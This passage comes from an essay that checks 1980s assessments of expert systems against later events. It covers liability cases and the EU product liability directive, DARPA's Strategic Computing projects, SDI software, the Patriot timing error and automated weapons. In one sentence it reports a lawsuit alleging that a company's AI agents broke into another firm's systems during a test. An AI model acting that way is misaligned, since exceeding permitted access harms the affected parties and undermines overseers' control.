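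The best-known case is XCON, Digital Equipment's configuration program. OTA's list included it, under its earlier name R1, among the four systems in routine use. Because XCON was useful, the company kept adding rules and tasks to it until people described it as an "unmaintainable dinosaur". Frederichs and Rader write that uncontrolled growth threatened to make XCON unmanageable, but this does not mean that Digital Equipment gave it up.

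The developers whom Frederichs and Rader interviewed had learned from such cases. Nearly all considered a plain collection of rules outdated, and one said that "the rule swamp doesn't work". They divided their programs into modules and let customers update the facts but not the structure. As one put it, "New instances, yes, but not new rules!" This helped keep a system under control, but it also made the customer dependent on the developer, whose staff changed jobs often and took their understanding of the system with them.

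All this made expert systems a poor product. A software company makes money by selling the same program many times, but each expert system required developers to study one customer's problem in depth. Frederichs and Rader concluded that the technology did not suit mass production and that its best opportunity was in awkward individual cases that ordinary programmers turned down. This also explains the optimism that had puzzled them, because customers paid for the developer's analysis and advice as well as the program, and that income could sustain a small firm. Some projects even succeeded without a program, because the customer no longer needed one once the specialist's work had a clear structure.

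### Rules inside ordinary software

One could reply that expert systems did spread, but people stopped calling them that. The developers in the survey were already moving from separate expert systems to components inside larger programs. Dostal writes that a new technology usually catches on in many places, but in an adapted form and as one part of something older. Success can also hide this spread, as Frederichs and Rader show with chess computers, which nobody counted as artificial intelligence any longer once they sold well.

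This has some merit. The two medical programs on OTA's list did narrow, repetitive interpretation that fits easily into a laboratory's routine. Tax software, a more familiar example, asks a series of questions, applies rules about income and deductions, and works out a result, much as the pump program does. It also avoids the worst bottleneck, getting knowledge from specialists, because tax law is already written down.

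But the reply supports the premise only if "expert system" is defined loosely. If every program with "if this, then that" rules counts, then so does payroll software, and the term no longer distinguishes the programs that worried the assessors. They worried mainly about programs that would stand in for a specialist's judgement, which a component that checks entries on a form rarely does. Frederichs and Rader were alarmed by the quiet spread of AI methods, because it might bring unreliable practices into software that people depended on. But that is a warning about faulty software, not about programs that take a specialist's place.

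### The premise in 2026

Some of the firms that Frederichs and Rader visited were already working on neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to examples, so no specialist has to state the rules. Today's AI models are neural networks, and they have spread more widely than expert systems ever did. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Gallup found in "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it every day.

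These figures cover one country and include a good deal of occasional use. Still, more than half of employees is enough to pass the threshold for the workforce as a whole, though not necessarily for each profession. The forecast of wide use had failed at the end of 2000, but in December 2026 it counts as having come true late and through a different technology. Many warnings that nobody could test in 2000 for lack of systems can now be tested on programs that work in a completely different way.

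## Who pays when a program gives bad advice

Suppose the water company from the pump example buys its program from a software firm. The program misses a leaking intake pipe and recommends a new filter. A technician fits one and restarts the pump. The motor overheats and starts a fire that damages the house next door, and the neighbour wants somebody to pay for the repairs.

Without the program, the main question would be whether the technician had been careless, but with it several more people may share the blame, most of whom have never heard of the neighbour. Goebel and colleagues traced the chain of people behind an expert system, which includes the specialist, the knowledge engineer, a programmer and sometimes an outside firm that supplies the shell. A developer coordinates the work and sells the result to the user, typically a doctor, a lawyer or a company, who in turn serves a customer.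 The neighbour could blame each of them for something, and each would have a defence.

| Person | Possible mistake | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic (the specialist) | Never mentioned leaks | Answered every question truthfully |
| Knowledge engineer | Never asked about leaks | Is no mechanic and had to rely on one |
| Programmer | Built in no warning for cases outside the rules | Coded the rules correctly |
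| Maker of the shell | Did not explain the shell's limits | Sold a shell that worked as described |
| Developer | Tested the program too little | Could not have tested every case |
| Technician | Did not look at the pipe | Had the program for exactly this kind of fault |

As the work goes on, it also becomes hard to tell who was responsible for a given rule. At the start, the mechanic knows nothing about coding rules and the knowledge engineer knows nothing about pumps, but they learn from each other with every round of changes. A correct knowledge base and a correct inference engine can also produce a wrong answer together. Two other German authors, Koch and Schnupp, had suggested documenting the whole development. Goebel and colleagues recommended this too, but doubted that it would settle who owed what, because if the partners accept every recorded change as part of the contract, no change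 can count as a breach.

### Negligence, strict liability and the word "product"

In negligence law, an injured person has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The neighbour would have to find out how the firm built the program, identify the right person in the table and prove that a careful person would have acted differently. If everybody took reasonable care but the rule was still missing, the neighbour would get nothing.

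Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect in its product even if nobody was careless. The injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The usual justification is that manufacturers can test their products and spread the cost of accidents over all their buyers. Strict liability would help the neighbour a great deal, because it would no longer matter whether the mechanic or the knowledge engineer had forgotten the leak.

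Strict liability covered products, not services. A consultant normally owes the client reasonable care, not a correct answer. An expert system resembles a product because a firm can sell many identical copies of it, but each copy gives advice, as a consultant does.

Germany's Product Liability Act, in force since 1 January 1990, applied to movable things, and lawyers disagreed about whether even ordinary software counted as a movable thing. According to Goebel and colleagues, the Federal Court of Justice had applied the law of sales to standard software, and some authors concluded from this that software must be a thing. But in a 1970 case the same court had left open whether its own older rules on producers' liability covered the information in a book.

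American lawyers faced the same problem, which Adams and Gray addressed in a 1987 article, "Strict Liability for the Malfunction of a Medical Expert System". The courts had already dealt with a similar question about printed information. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court treated a chart for landing aircraft as a product and upheld the publisher's liability, although the dangerous landing procedure came from the government. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. It compared the charts to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. In passing, it suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

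Goebel and colleagues would have classed expert systems with books, for three reasons: an expert system contains a specialist's individual knowledge, which different users may interpret differently; using it well takes experience; and developers should therefore, for the time being, supply it only to other specialists. The first reason is not very convincing, since a pilot also has to interpret a landing chart. The other two are better, but they hold only while the public has no access to the programs.

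Even if the program counted as a product, the neighbour would still have to prove a defect. That is easy enough when a brake fails, but a medical program may give an answer that one school of doctors accepts and another rejects, or be used on a patient with a disease that nobody knew about when the program was built. Goebel and colleagues also saw a problem with causation. If a competent doctor could not see the program's mistake and passed it on to the patient, the doctor made the same mistake, so the program's share in the harm is hard to isolate.

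The buyer of a faulty program was not much better off. Under German sales law, a doctor could return the program or demand a lower price. The doctor could recover the cost of time wasted learning it only if the seller had guaranteed a feature the program lacked or had acted deceitfully.

### Five claims about liability

These arguments contain five claims that later events can test, here without their hedges:

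1. It will be very hard, if it is possible at all, to establish who caused the damage done by an expert system.
2. Courts will hold the user responsible for the system's results, and not only for the decision to use it.
3. Product liability will play no significant part in cases about expert systems.
4. Once a system belongs to the accepted standard of a profession, its members will have a duty to use it.
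5. The existing liability rules will not be enough.

The first claim comes from the Bundestag commission's 1990 report, as summarised by Goebel and colleagues, who made the other four themselves. Their study appeared in February 1992, a little over a year too late to count as a 1980s assessment, so any total for the decade should leave out those four claims. They are still worth scoring because they address questions the commission raised but did not answer.

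None of these authors predicted a wave of lawsuits. Goebel and colleagues expected that developers and buyers, knowing how uncertain the law was, would settle their disputes privately for a good while.

### No judgments, but deaths from ordinary software

Goebel and colleagues searched the largest German legal database and found no judgments on expert systems. No American ruling from the 1980s on who must pay for an expert system's wrong advice seems to be known either. The absence of rulings fits the forecast that disputes would be settled privately, but so few systems were in daily use that there may have been little to settle. Goebel and colleagues warned against concluding that conflicts could not arise, since disputes about ordinary computer systems had also taken a long time to reach the courts.

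Ordinary software was already killing people. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer patients built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays instead of an electron beam and corrected it within seconds. Part of the machine followed the correction, but the beam stayed at the far higher strength needed to produce X-rays, without the metal target that should have been in its path. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". An older model had the same programming error, but an independent safety circuit had kept it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

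The victims had a simpler legal position than the neighbour because they could sue the manufacturer of a machine, which is clearly a product. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the software. Tracing the mistake was still difficult. A single programmer had written the code and later left the company, and in one lawsuit none of the employees the lawyers questioned could describe that person's training or experience.

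The accidents happened before the commission reported, so they do not count as a successful prediction. They do help show where the gap in liability was. A machine's manufacturer was strictly liable for the whole machine, including its software, but there might be nobody strictly liable for a program that only gave advice.

As of the end of 2000, all five claims get the verdict "untested because the premise was never met". Legislators had not acted either. When the European Union amended its product liability directive in 1999, it added farm produce but not software.

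### Software becomes a product

The EU's original product liability directive dated from 1985, and nearly forty years later it was still unclear how its definitions applied to software. *Directive 2024/2853* (European Union, 2024) replaces it. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new definition of a product includes software. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that day, so nobody has yet been able to use them.

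Under the new rules, the neighbour would no longer have to argue that a program is a product. A court could order the software firm to disclose evidence. If the case was still too complex to prove, but the neighbour had shown that a defect was likely, the court could presume the defect and leave the firm to disprove it. If several firms were liable, the neighbour could claim the full sum from any one of them, leaving the firms to split the cost. These provisions address most of the problems in the table of excuses.

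In the United States, the question came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will decide either point in that case. Goebel and colleagues had discussed a German version of the speech argument. If expert systems were media like the press, the constitution would leave legislators much less room to regulate their makers, and no court had decided whether the systems were.

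The third claim, that product liability would play no significant part, therefore did not come true. Goebel and colleagues were thinking of programs used by specialists, and *Garcia* concerned a consumer app. But they did not limit their conclusion to the specialists of the day, and the EU directive also covers patients injured by a doctor's software.

The fifth claim, that existing rules would not be enough, came true later, if the test is whether a legislature changed its liability law because the old law did not fit such programs. It deserves only limited credit, because the new directive also covers ordinary software, so AI was only part of the reason for it. The EU also dropped its plan for liability rules written specifically for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed those rules in 2022 and withdrew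 them in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for their return, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act was enough.

The directive also does not cover lost money, the most common harm from bad advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for the money an agent loses, and cites JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the customer. If the water company's program had recommended a useless €20,000 repair and no fire had resulted, the directive would not cover the loss. Goebel and colleagues had suggested a broader remedy in which everyone from the specialist to the user would pay into a common insurance pool that compensated victims regardless of cause or fault. They also recognized that insurers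 might hesitate because nobody could estimate the risk.

### The user still answers for the result

Goebel and colleagues thought that courts would very probably not let users blame the program, partly for fear that an injured customer could then recover damages from neither the user nor the developer. A user has to understand what a system can do in order to use it sensibly, and can therefore be expected to judge its results. In their view, the user's responsibility would increase.

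A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), matches this closely. A passenger asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after the trip. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the information, found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline was the user in the German study's sense, because it had the contract with the customer. The tribunal needed only ordinary negligence law to decide the case, and the loss was purely financial, which the EU directive does not cover.

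In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing one of them. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, which Tesla had said it would appeal. The driver's larger share of the blame supports the second claim, but Tesla's larger share of the money shows that a manufacturer can still be liable when the user is also responsible. The claim came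 true later and through another technology, with *Moffatt* as the first clear case.

The fourth claim is that a professional might also be at fault for not using a good system. German doctors must follow the recognised rules of medical science. Goebel and colleagues reasoned that if a diagnostic program ever became part of that standard, doctors would have to use it. They then asked what a doctor should do when the program contradicted the doctor's own judgement. A court might side with any conscientious doctor who followed conventional medicine, or it might require a second opinion. They thought neither was a real solution, because neither settles whether the doctor or the program is the better diagnostician.

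American courts can require a precaution before a profession adopts it as standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. A lawyer could make the same argument about a diagnostic program today. But no court seems to have held a professional liable for failing to consult an AI system, and it is still hard to find a system that is part of the accepted standard outside narrow tasks.

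### Finding out who caused the damage

The commission's own claim that it would be very hard to establish who had caused the damage was wrong if it meant that courts would be unable to blame anyone. The jury in *Benavides* divided the blame by percentage, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* assigned it without difficulty. The claim was more accurate if it meant that injured people would have great difficulty proving their case. The European Commission proposed the new directive in 2022 partly because it considered the burden of proof too heavy in complex cases, including those about AI-enabled products, and the directive contains presumptions to address this problem.

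The wording, though second-hand, supports the milder reading, because the commission expected great difficulty but did not rule out success. The verdict is "came true later or through another technology". It is weaker than the verdict on the user's responsibility because it is based on legislators' findings rather than a count of failed lawsuits.

The problem persists. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, partly about how to assign responsibility along the chain of firms behind an AI system. The chain in the German study had about seven links. A modern one may also include the company that trained the underlying model, another that adapted it, and the many people whose writing was used to train it. The neighbour could not question any of them about a missing rule.

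### The British proposal for a law

The British working party proposed a law against misleading the public about expert systems. Richard Thomas mentions in Ravetz and colleagues that it also called for people to start thinking about how to regulate the construction and use of such systems. Both are recommendations, so neither gets a verdict.

Still, the EU eventually adopted something close to the proposed law. Article 50 of its AI Act requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, 37 years after the British proposal, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) gives the same date for the start of enforcement.

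Article 50 differs from the working party's proposal. The working party wanted to leave nobody "in any doubt about the nature" of a system, in Tebbutt's words, which might include its limits as well as the fact that it is a machine. Goebel and colleagues wanted professionals to tell their clients whenever they use an expert system. Article 50 mainly protects people who deal with a system directly, so it does not cover a patient whose doctor consults one in another room.

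### A real gap, or ordinary law at work?

The assessors may have found a genuine gap in the law decades early. The best evidence is the EU directive, which settles the question they raised about software and eases the burden of proof that worried them. But there is no known case in which an injured person went without compensation because a court could not decide whether an expert system was a product or a service.

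The opposite view is that ordinary law was adequate. The Therac-25 victims obtained settlements, and the Air Canada passenger and the *Benavides* plaintiffs won under rules not written for AI. This view fits the American and Canadian cases better, but those cases may give too favourable a picture, because people who could not identify a defendant, or could not afford the experts to prove a defect, are unlikely to appear in court records. Settlements also do not make the law any more certain.

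California's case against OpenAI illustrates how broadly ordinary law can apply. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke into another firm's systems during a test. California relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares, so it does not have to show that an AI model is a product or that any particular customer received bad advice. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The case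 is only weeks old, and there has been no ruling.

European law would help less in such a case, because the new directive applies to products on the market or in service, not to laboratory experiments. According to Stanciuc, the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that would also cover testing and development.

On balance, the assessors were right that the law was unclear but wrong in thinking courts would need new statutes to award damages. Their claims about proof and legislation fit Europe, where a new statute followed, but American and Canadian courts decided cases under the old rules. Each lag in the table runs from the year of publication to the first clear case.

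| Claim | Source | End of 2000 | December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard to establish who caused the damage | Bundestag commission, 1990 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 32 years (EU proposal, 2022) |
| Users answer for the system's results | Goebel and colleagues, 1992 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 32 years (*Moffatt*, 2024) |
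| Product liability plays no significant part | Goebel and colleagues, 1992 | Untested | Did not come true | None |
| Professionals have a duty to use a mature system | Goebel and colleagues, 1992 | Untested | Untested | None |
| Existing liability rules are not enough | Goebel and colleagues, 1992 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 32 years (EU directive, 2024) |
| A law should stop public systems from misleading people | British working party, 1989 | Recommendation, no verdict | Recommendation, no verdict | 37 years to a similar law (2026) |

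## Machines that act without a human decision

In the pump example, a technician can look at the pipe before following the program's advice. The British working party worried most about systems that act without this check. Jim Hawkins, a reviewer in Ravetz and colleagues, describes them as taking an action "of some consequence" directly, "without a human authority in the decision loop". Tebbutt's worst examples are programs that control missiles, power stations and unmanned battlefield vehicles, and programs that trade with each other.

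### Too little time and no realistic test

The argument for such systems is that a person may not be able to take in information quickly enough to act on it when missiles seem to be on their way or a reactor seems about to melt down. A program can react at once. But then nobody has a chance to notice a wrong stored fact, a rule that does not fit the case, or an input the program's builders never planned for. In an earlier column, Tebbutt imagined a spy satellite's computers mistaking a flock of birds for missiles.

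Engineers normally hope to find such errors by testing. The working party objected that a battlefield system is very complex and nobody can test it in realistic conditions, so its users cannot know whether it works "until it is too late". Hawkins replied that ordinary software has the same weakness. In 1980 the computer scientist Tony Hoare had urged American military programmers not to write safety-critical software in the language Ada, because he thought it too complex to verify.

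Without their hedges, the warnings come down to six claims:

1. The users of a battlefield system will learn how reliable it is only when it fails in combat.
2. Short warning times will push people out of the decision to fire at incoming missiles.
3. Short warning times will push people out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.
4. Secrecy will keep the public from examining military systems.
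5. Programs will take over emergency decisions in nuclear reactors.
6. Programs will drive vehicles with nobody in control, and people will get hurt.

All six are second-hand, and only the first rests on a direct quotation. Tebbutt does not separate shooting at incoming missiles from launching nuclear weapons in response. These need to be separate claims because a false alarm would waste an interceptor in the first case but could start a nuclear war in the second.

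### DARPA's plan

DARPA, the American military research agency, also started from the shortage of time, but concluded in *Strategic Computing* (1983) that the armed forces needed more capable programs. It gave the example of a radar that was supposed to follow every aircraft it detected. In a then-recent conflict, an enemy that owned the same radar sent aircraft in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not add it to the software. Programmers at home took several days to write and test it and have it flown out.

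DARPA expected expert systems to cope better because people could quickly change the systems' stored knowledge. It planned three military applications and, as OTA understood the plan, meant to demonstrate significant capabilities within ten years.

The autonomous vehicle would scout for the army, crossing up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h and reporting what it found. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would take 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The pilot's associate would monitor an aircraft's systems, give tactical advice and take spoken commands. The battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts by guessing the enemy's intentions, proposing responses and estimating the outcome of each.

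Only the vehicle would operate without a person. DARPA described the associate as "not replacing but complementing the pilot", and the commander would still choose among the options. But DARPA wrote that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

### The case against it

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, answered DARPA in an article that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They agreed with DARPA that war is unpredictable, but thought this was a reason to keep programs away from critical decisions. When you direct a friend to your house, they wrote, you do not explain what to do about fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend has common sense. Nobody can write all of that common sense down as rules, so a program will sometimes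 react wrongly to an event its designers did not foresee.

DARPA's radar story supports the critics' argument better than DARPA's. An expert system with easily changed rules might have shortened the delay, but a person would still have had to notice the new tactic and work out the new rule.

The critics also pointed to false alarms in the American missile warning system. The causes included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator loaded on the wrong drive. In every case, people had enough time to recognise the mistake. Terry Winograd, another member of the group, used the moon example in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and argued that expert systems would greatly increase the potential for such errors.

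Ornstein, Smith and Suchman somewhat overstated DARPA's position by taking "almost complete reliance" to mean that computers would control strategic weapons in general, when DARPA's sentence was about defence. But officials had given them cause for alarm. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, a panel acknowledged that a space laser might have to hit Soviet missiles so soon after launch that a computer would make the decision. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

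OTA raised a more practical doubt in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*. It wrote that the moon landings were mainly an engineering problem, whereas DARPA's programme needed scientific breakthroughs, and nobody could predict what they would be or when they would come. A robot tank, for instance, would have to distinguish trees it could run over from those it had to avoid.

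### What became of the three projects

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a white box on eight wheels that weighed eight tons. *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002) reports that in May 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre in just under 18 minutes. The camera guided it for 870 metres, and it drove the rest on stored data. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and sunlight glinting off pebbles all interfered with its vision system. A method that found the road on flat ground failed on hills, and one that worked on hills failed on curves. DARPA kept scheduling public demonstrations, so the engineers built whatever the next one required. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the firm could not test it in a car park.

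The vehicle did improve. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, and that November it averaged 14 km/h on a road, with a top speed of 20 km/h. This was still a third of the speed DARPA wanted, and the army had little use for the vehicle. One officer complained that anything so big, slow and white would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

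The forecast failed by its own date of 1993, but the driving part came true later. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 212 km desert race. Stanford University's winning car averaged about 31 km/h. It met the plan's distance but not the whole plan, because it followed a route DARPA had supplied and did no scouting. The car also learned partly from examples, an approach that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had moved towards earlier. By the mid-1990s their second Navlab vehicle, which used neural networks, had reached about 100 km/h on a highway. Roland notes that DARPA's programme had discounted neural networks.

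The pilot's associate got as far as a simulator. It combined five expert systems, which handled planning, tactics, the state of the aircraft, the situation around it and communication with the pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a test in March 1988 in which the program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Faster computers could fix that, but the five systems also gave conflicting advice, and the program could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not enter service. Two of its managers wrote that year that nobody had adequate techniques for checking such systems.

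Parts of the idea are now used in aircraft. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness. The system takes a consequential action without a human decision, and few people would want it removed. But it does only one thing, far less than the adviser DARPA described, so the forecast did not come true at either date.

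Battle management was the success. The developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data as the headquarters, but isolated it so that it could not affect real operations. Naval officers used the programs and reported problems. By 1987 the system could do some tasks in 90 minutes that had taken 15 hours, and the first of its expert systems was soon helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. The forecast came true if it required only a working aid to commanders. But the original plan also had the program revise its own rules after each phase of a battle, and nothing suggests that it ever did.

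The test room also shows that the British working party exaggerated how hard it was to test a military system. Its builders could use real data and real users, but they could not reproduce an enemy trying to deceive the program.

DARPA spent over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. Of its three showcase applications, only battle management entered use within the decade.

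### Missile-defence software

The largest automated system under discussion was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme against Soviet nuclear missiles. Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether anyone could write dependable software for it. In *SDI* (1988), OTA noted that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections, but a missile defence would probably have only one real use. OTA saw a significant probability that the system would then suffer a "catastrophic failure", which it defined, by its own admission arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance.

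SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without testing them completely. One of their examples was Aegis, the navy's system for defending ships against air attack. OTA answered that Aegis differed too much from a full missile defence to serve as a model.

OTA's report appeared in May 1988. On 3 July the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Navy investigators found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

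A person made this decision, so the shootdown is not a case of a machine acting alone. It also happened too early to test the 1989 book's predictions. Still, it is evidence about the remedy that the working party and DARPA's critics preferred. A person who expects an attack and has only a few minutes to decide may misread a correct display. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had allowed for this when they wrote that there might be no reliable way to decide in such conditions, with computers or with humans.

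OTA's own forecast remains untested. The Clinton administration dropped the plan for weapons in space in 1993. The United States has kept a small force of long-range interceptors since 2004 but has never fired one in war, and President Trump's order of January 2025 for a new, partly space-based shield is too recent to settle the matter. In April 2024 Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles. That counts against the idea that a complex defence must collapse in its first big battle, but the comparison is imperfect because Israel had been using parts of its system for years, and the Soviet Union could have sent thousands of nuclear warheads with decoys.

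### The Patriot failures

We can check the first claim against a smaller missile defence system, the Patriot. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the failure to software.

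The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary numbers, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut it off and lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. The error had therefore grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky and did not detect the missile.

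The army had never used the Patriot against Scuds and had not expected it to run for so long. GAO reports that two weeks before the strike, Israeli data had shown the system losing accuracy after eight hours. The army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. The delay closely resembles the one in DARPA's radar story eight years earlier.

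Engineers could have found this flaw without a war by leaving a battery running in a car park for four days. The working party was therefore wrong to blame only the impossibility of testing. Engineers also have to think of the right test, and they missed this one because nobody expected the battery to be used that way. The outcome still matches the working party's claim, since the people at Dhahran learned of the fatal error only after the missile had hit. The Patriot ran ordinary software, so the verdict on that claim is "came true later or through another technology", after a lag of only two years. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's claim came true as described, because their point about unforeseen events covered any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence.

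### Who decides to fire

Some defences could already fire by themselves when the working party wrote. Since 1980 the US Navy had used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Only a harmful firing after 1989 can therefore count for the second claim. One happened on the same day as the Dhahran strike, when an Iraqi missile was heading for the battleship USS *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse the missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the strips. Several rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was seriously hurt.

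On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq War, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistakenly detected an incoming missile. *Army of None* (Paul Scharre, 2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was set to fire automatically. The system fired, and its missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

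The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found in 2005 that the designers had made the Patriot largely automatic to deal with heavy missile attacks. In this war Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Automatic fire might be appropriate when dozens of missiles arrive at once and nearly everything on the screen is hostile, but here nearly everything was friendly. By choosing the automatic setting, people still influenced the result without selecting the target themselves.

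Nuclear launch, by contrast, has remained a human decision. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version, but the final one left the decision to a few officers in a bunker. American policy has long required a person to make the decision, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, without Russia, that humans should keep control of the use of nuclear weapons.

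The third claim did not come true by either date, as no government is known to have handed the decision to a machine. Warning times did not shrink much after 1989, but they were already short enough for the claim's warning to apply. A missile from a Russian silo reaches the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine can arrive much sooner, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. The outcome is less reassuring than it may seem, because leaders would still be relying on what computers showed them.

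### What the public could see

OTA delivered a classified version of its missile-defence study in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating over what it could publish. The Pentagon refused to clear the last three chapters, which covered countermeasures and whether the system could survive an attack. OTA believed that these chapters contained nothing new to an adversary and that the refusal "stifles rational public debate". Secrecy also affected developers. Many researchers at Carnegie Mellon who worked on the navy's battle management system had no security clearance, so they built their programs on invented data and handed them over twice a year to see whether they worked.

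The public could still read nine chapters on an unbuilt weapon system, including the one on software. The navy published much of its *Vincennes* investigation within two months, and GAO explained the Patriot error a year after the Dhahran attack. DARPA invited the press to watch its vehicle.

The fourth claim is too vague to score. Hawkins wrote only that secrecy "shrouds" the development of such systems. That could mean that the public would learn nothing, which was wrong, or that outsiders would learn too little, or too late to prevent an accident, which was often right.

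### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Israel's Harpy, on sale in the 1990s, fits this definition. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Recognising a radar signal is fairly easy, but telling a soldier from a farmer requires the kind of judgement that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted a program could have.

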